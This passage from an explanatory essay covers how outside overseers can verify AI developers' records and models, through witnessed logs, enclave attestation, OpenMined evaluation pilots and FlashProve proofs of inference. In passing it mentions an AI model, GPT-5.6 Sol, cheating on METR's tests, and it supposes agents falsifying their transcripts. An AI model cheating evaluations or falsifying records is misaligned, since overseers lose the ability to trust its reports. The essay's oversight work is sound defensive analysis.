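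If the company also tells the witness how many entries the log has, an overseer can pick entry numbers at random and ask for those entries, so the company can't choose which records to show. If OpenAI had logged its agents' transcripts this way in July, METR could have drawn its own sample from a known total, instead of using the agents' message board to estimate how much was missing.

A witnessed log can still be false. If the software had recorded £900 when the agent paid £9,000, or had not recorded the payment at all, every check would still pass. The company can also change an entry before it sends the root, so sending a root every minute instead of every midnight cuts the time available for alterations from up to a day to up to a minute.

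### Live copies, outside storage and the overseer's own equipment

A root can show that an entry is missing, but it can't restore it. If the company sends the overseer a copy of each entry as the agent works, the overseer keeps the entry whatever happens to the original. Live copies would have filled many of the gaps that computer resets left in OpenAI's July transcripts.

Confidentiality is a much bigger problem than storage, because transcripts can contain customers' data and details of unreleased models. The storage needed is small. If the 1,300 transcripts METR read averaged 5 million tokens, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

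An outside storage firm could hold encrypted copies that it couldn't read. If the company alone held the key, it could refuse to hand it over after an incident. The company could instead give half of the key to the storage firm and half to a regulator, who could then open the records together without the company's help. Ideally, the storage firm wouldn't get much of its income from the company, though it has less room for leniency than a pollution auditor because it doesn't judge what it stores.

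Overseers can also record events with their own equipment. A device on the connection between a company's agents and the internet could record where traffic went, even if the agents falsified their transcripts. It would need protection from tampering by the company, as nuclear inspectors' sealed detectors do. It usually couldn't read encrypted traffic, and it would miss anything sent over another connection. The overseer can instead run the test environment on its own computers and leave only the model with the developer, as the UK institute does.

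### How a secure enclave signs what it runs

Live copies and witnessed logs both start from whatever the company's software writes. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can show which software that was. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory and that the machine's operator cannot ordinarily inspect or change.

The protection starts at the factory, where a chip maker such as Intel or AMD builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a key for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what happens next:

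1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software fingerprints the next one before handing over control to it. The layers run from the machine's basic start-up code to the program that does the work.
2. The chip signs a report of all the fingerprints. This is the attestation.
3. The report includes a new encryption key, so the overseer knows that its connection leads to this enclave and not to some other machine.
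4. The overseer sends a random number, which must appear in the report. This stops the company from reusing an old one.
5. The overseer compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects, and sends its data only if they all match.

A fingerprint is useful only if the overseer knows which program it belongs to. The developers of the enclave software therefore publish source code that produces an identical program no matter who builds it. An overseer can build the program and calculate the fingerprint itself, or rely on someone else who has done so. If the published fingerprint is wrong, one honest person can expose the error by rebuilding the program.

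An enclave can also make a log harder to forge, because if the signing key exists only inside the approved program, the company can't write a convincing entry anywhere else. The approved program can still make mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An attestation of that package would still have been correct, so they want records to include the settings and rules in force.

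### Who the overseer still has to trust

The overseer has to trust the chip maker to keep its signing keys safe. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because every customer gets the same software, which makes the software a poor way to target one evaluator.

They also think the company that runs the machine would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection, because the keys never leave the hardware. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for speed, so users must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* similarly reports that Nvidia's stated protections for its H100, a chip widely used for AI, do not cover sophisticated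 physical attacks.

Physical access matters more in AI oversight than in ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents an enclave has little reason to think the cloud provider wants its records, but an evaluator testing a developer's model may be using a machine that belongs to the developer or one of its investors. The evaluator could ask for a data centre that neither owns, or for cameras and seals around the machine.

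Recent events also suggest some caution about enclave-based providers. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three, but three cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Miller recommends keeping attestations and code changes in public logs so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

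### Two enclave pilots with AI developers

The UK institute asks companies not to log its tests, but it can't check whether they comply. In an enclave, only software that both sides have approved can read the test questions, so an evaluator could test a closed model without showing them to the developer. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with AI developers twice.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
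|---|---|---|
| Partners | Staff of Anthropic and the UK institute | Google, the evaluator AVERI, the benchmark group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute |
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model |
| Questions | Five rows of a biology dataset | Private safety prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Machine | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
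| Stated slowdown | Under 5 percent | Under 5 percent |

The slowdown figures come from earlier work that the two teams cite, not from timing these tests. They are plausible, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives an overhead of less than 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test in which people took up far more time than the hardware. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the data, run the model and return the results. But neither side had anything real to protect, and the evaluators could see the model's full design.

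The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Each party loaded its own material into the enclave through an encrypted connection, and the code ran only after both had approved it. Both also had code they wanted to hide, and hidden code might copy the other side's secrets. The software therefore lets the hidden parts use only an agreed list of basic operations that can't send data out, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Whoever rents the machine can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.

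OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls the model "frontier-class," which is generous for one of Google's smaller models from 2025. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust it not to interfere physically with its own machine. Half of the pilot paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The pilot still matters because a leading developer had never before put a closed model in an enclave with another organisation's secret test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had estimated that secure outside evaluations of this kind were one to four years away.

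The design works best for fixed questions with simple scores. The evaluator receives only totals, which protects the model but also hides the kind of detail that helped METR spot GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The two sides could agree to release some transcripts, but the developer would then want to check their contents.

The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The enclave can fingerprint the weights it loads, but this only helps if someone can compare the result with a fingerprint of the model customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would confirm that a test ran on the relevant model and could show that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

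Companies are starting to use enclaves in commercial services, mainly to protect customers' privacy. Microsoft's cloud has a service with a public list of approved models, software and standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has published a design for a similar system, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. If developers served their ordinary products from enclaves, evaluators could check the attestations without a special arrangement.

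### FlashProve's proofs of which model answered

Unlike an enclave's evidence, which depends on hardware that someone else holds, a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics. It lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For a language model, the calculation is inference (producing an answer), and the secret numbers are the weights.

Anthropic released a working prototype called FlashProve on November 2, 2026, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two stages:

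- **Commitment.** The provider publishes a fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- **Proof.** For each request, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer. The user checks it against the fingerprint.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together, and about 17 when it handled one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes. An ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds, without access to the weights.

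Making the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. This is a lot of computation, but far less than earlier methods needed. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

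An evaluator can detect a substituted model without a proof of every answer. Suppose a provider secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. If the evaluator asks for proofs of 50 past answers picked at random, it has about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching the substitution. One H100 could produce all 50 proofs in about eight minutes. If only one answer in 100 came from the cheaper model, 300 proofs would catch it 95 percent of the time. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9 percent to the provider's GPU time.

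Unlike most statistical tests of model identity, this method doesn't require the evaluator to have a trusted copy of the model, and an honest provider whose software works can always produce a valid proof. An evaluator could publish the fingerprint of the model it tested, and any customer could later check whether the product had the same one. This check would have immediately shown that Meta's special LMArena version of Llama 4 differed from the released version, even if the two had produced similar text.

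### Limits of FlashProve, and its competitors

Because Claude helped build FlashProve, Anthropic wanted stronger assurance than its staff could get by reading the code. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so outsiders don't have to trust Anthropic's or Claude's reasoning about those properties. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the program people will run all match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

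The part that generates the proofs has no such formal checking. An evaluator can accept this, because a faulty proof should fail the check. The risk is greater for the developer, because a fault in that part could reveal something about the weights.

FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while some agents' transcripts run to millions. Without that limit, at the same speed, proving a 5-million-token transcript would take a single H100 more than 12 hours. The tests also used weights with four bits of precision per number. A provider that served a more precise version would need a separate fingerprint for it, even though users might consider it the same model. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress."

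A valid proof identifies the weights but doesn't show whether they are safe, how the company trained them, or what other models it runs. An agent's actions also depend on the software around the model. If that software changes a command after the model writes it, the proof of the model's answer is still valid.

FlashProve has several competitors. One product, Attestable, has a reported speed of 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-parameter model. According to noze, Attestable's benchmarks were at an early stage, and as of August 12 outsiders could not repeat them or review the method. noze also cites a different prover that took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core, and warns against comparing figures from such different set-ups. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system,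 which aims to prove a model's whole calculation. FlashProve has an advantage for oversight because its code is published and a sceptic can run it.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on AI verification, explains that recomputation is the main alternative to these proofs. A checker runs the model again on a sample of requests and compares the results. This takes much less computation than producing a cryptographic proof, partly because a model can check a finished text faster than it can write one. The provider can also save compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate numbers for the checker to compare with its own. In laboratory tests, such fingerprints have detected changes to models, prompts and numerical precision without false alarms.

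The checker needs the model's weights, which developers of closed models won't share. The checker could work inside an enclave, but the evidence would still depend on the chip maker and the machine's owner. Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the checker has to allow for small differences. *safety cases we can check together 2* suggests that developers publish a fingerprint for every version of a model they release, in a form that gives the same answer each time it runs. It also calls for an unalterable record of the test runs that developers report when they release a model, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a published transcript is complete.

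### Correct signatures on partial records

Even the best of these methods can protect a record that covers only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, a register of 3,413 web addresses belonging to the verification company Certisyn, was incomplete by accident. It excluded 82 addresses, 74 because they hit its tool's size limit and eight because the tool had cut off compressed pages that looked larger than the limit once unpacked.

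Suppose a tool fingerprints a page of 10 million bytes but reads only the first 8,388,608. An enclave could attest the tool, sign the fingerprint and send it to ten witnesses. Every check would succeed, but someone could rewrite the last 1.6 million bytes without changing the fingerprint. An AI log has the same problem if the software that records an agent's commands cuts off long ones.

Comparing the length of each record with its expected length is also unreliable. Certisyn found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, and a length check alone would have missed 294 of them because their byte counts were the same as before.

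Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a record without a statement of its scope should support conclusions only about the part that someone observed. This would change how people read many AI safety claims. For example, a developer with valid proofs for 10,000 answers could claim that the approved model wrote those answers, but it would have to account for the rest of its computers before claiming that it runs no other model.

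### Why developers hesitate

Developers' most serious objection is that the weights could be stolen. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, support deeper outside access but warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft and tampering, including by governments. They would prefer evaluators to work on site but considered this unfeasible at the time. They recommend combining several protections, including enclaves, strict physical rules and contracts, chosen to suit the attackers a developer is likely to face. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* raises the related problem of protecting weights strongly while keeping systems fast and available. Three British public bodies, including the AI Security Institute, are jointly running a research programme on this problem.

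Enclaves could reduce the risk of theft, since the evaluator never holds the weights. But the largest models need many chips working together, and both pilots used single-H100 enclaves. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that a group of enclaves might leak information about a model through the pattern and timing of messages between chips. A developer could reasonably allow an enclave test of a small model but refuse one of its best model.

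Developers can reasonably object to the cost of proving every answer, but cost is a weak reason to refuse a few hundred proofs before a release. The engineering may cost more than the computing, because a developer would have to adapt FlashProve to its own model and audit the code that protects its weights. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's overview of tools for checking a treaty on AI, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. This seems right for treaties, where a government might spend heavily on cheating, but an evaluator who mainly wants to catch mistakes and casual substitutions could use some of the tools sooner.

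Developers also worry about giving outsiders confidential transcripts and about secret tests that they can't monitor for misuse. Neither worry applies to sending a witness the root of a log, which requires very few resources and reveals almost nothing.

A permanent log makes it harder for a company to delete records, including personal data that privacy law may require it to erase. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest making only the records that an audit's conclusions depend on tamper-proof. A company can also delete an entry but keep its fingerprint, so that the rest of the log still matches the witness's root and everyone can see that an entry was there.
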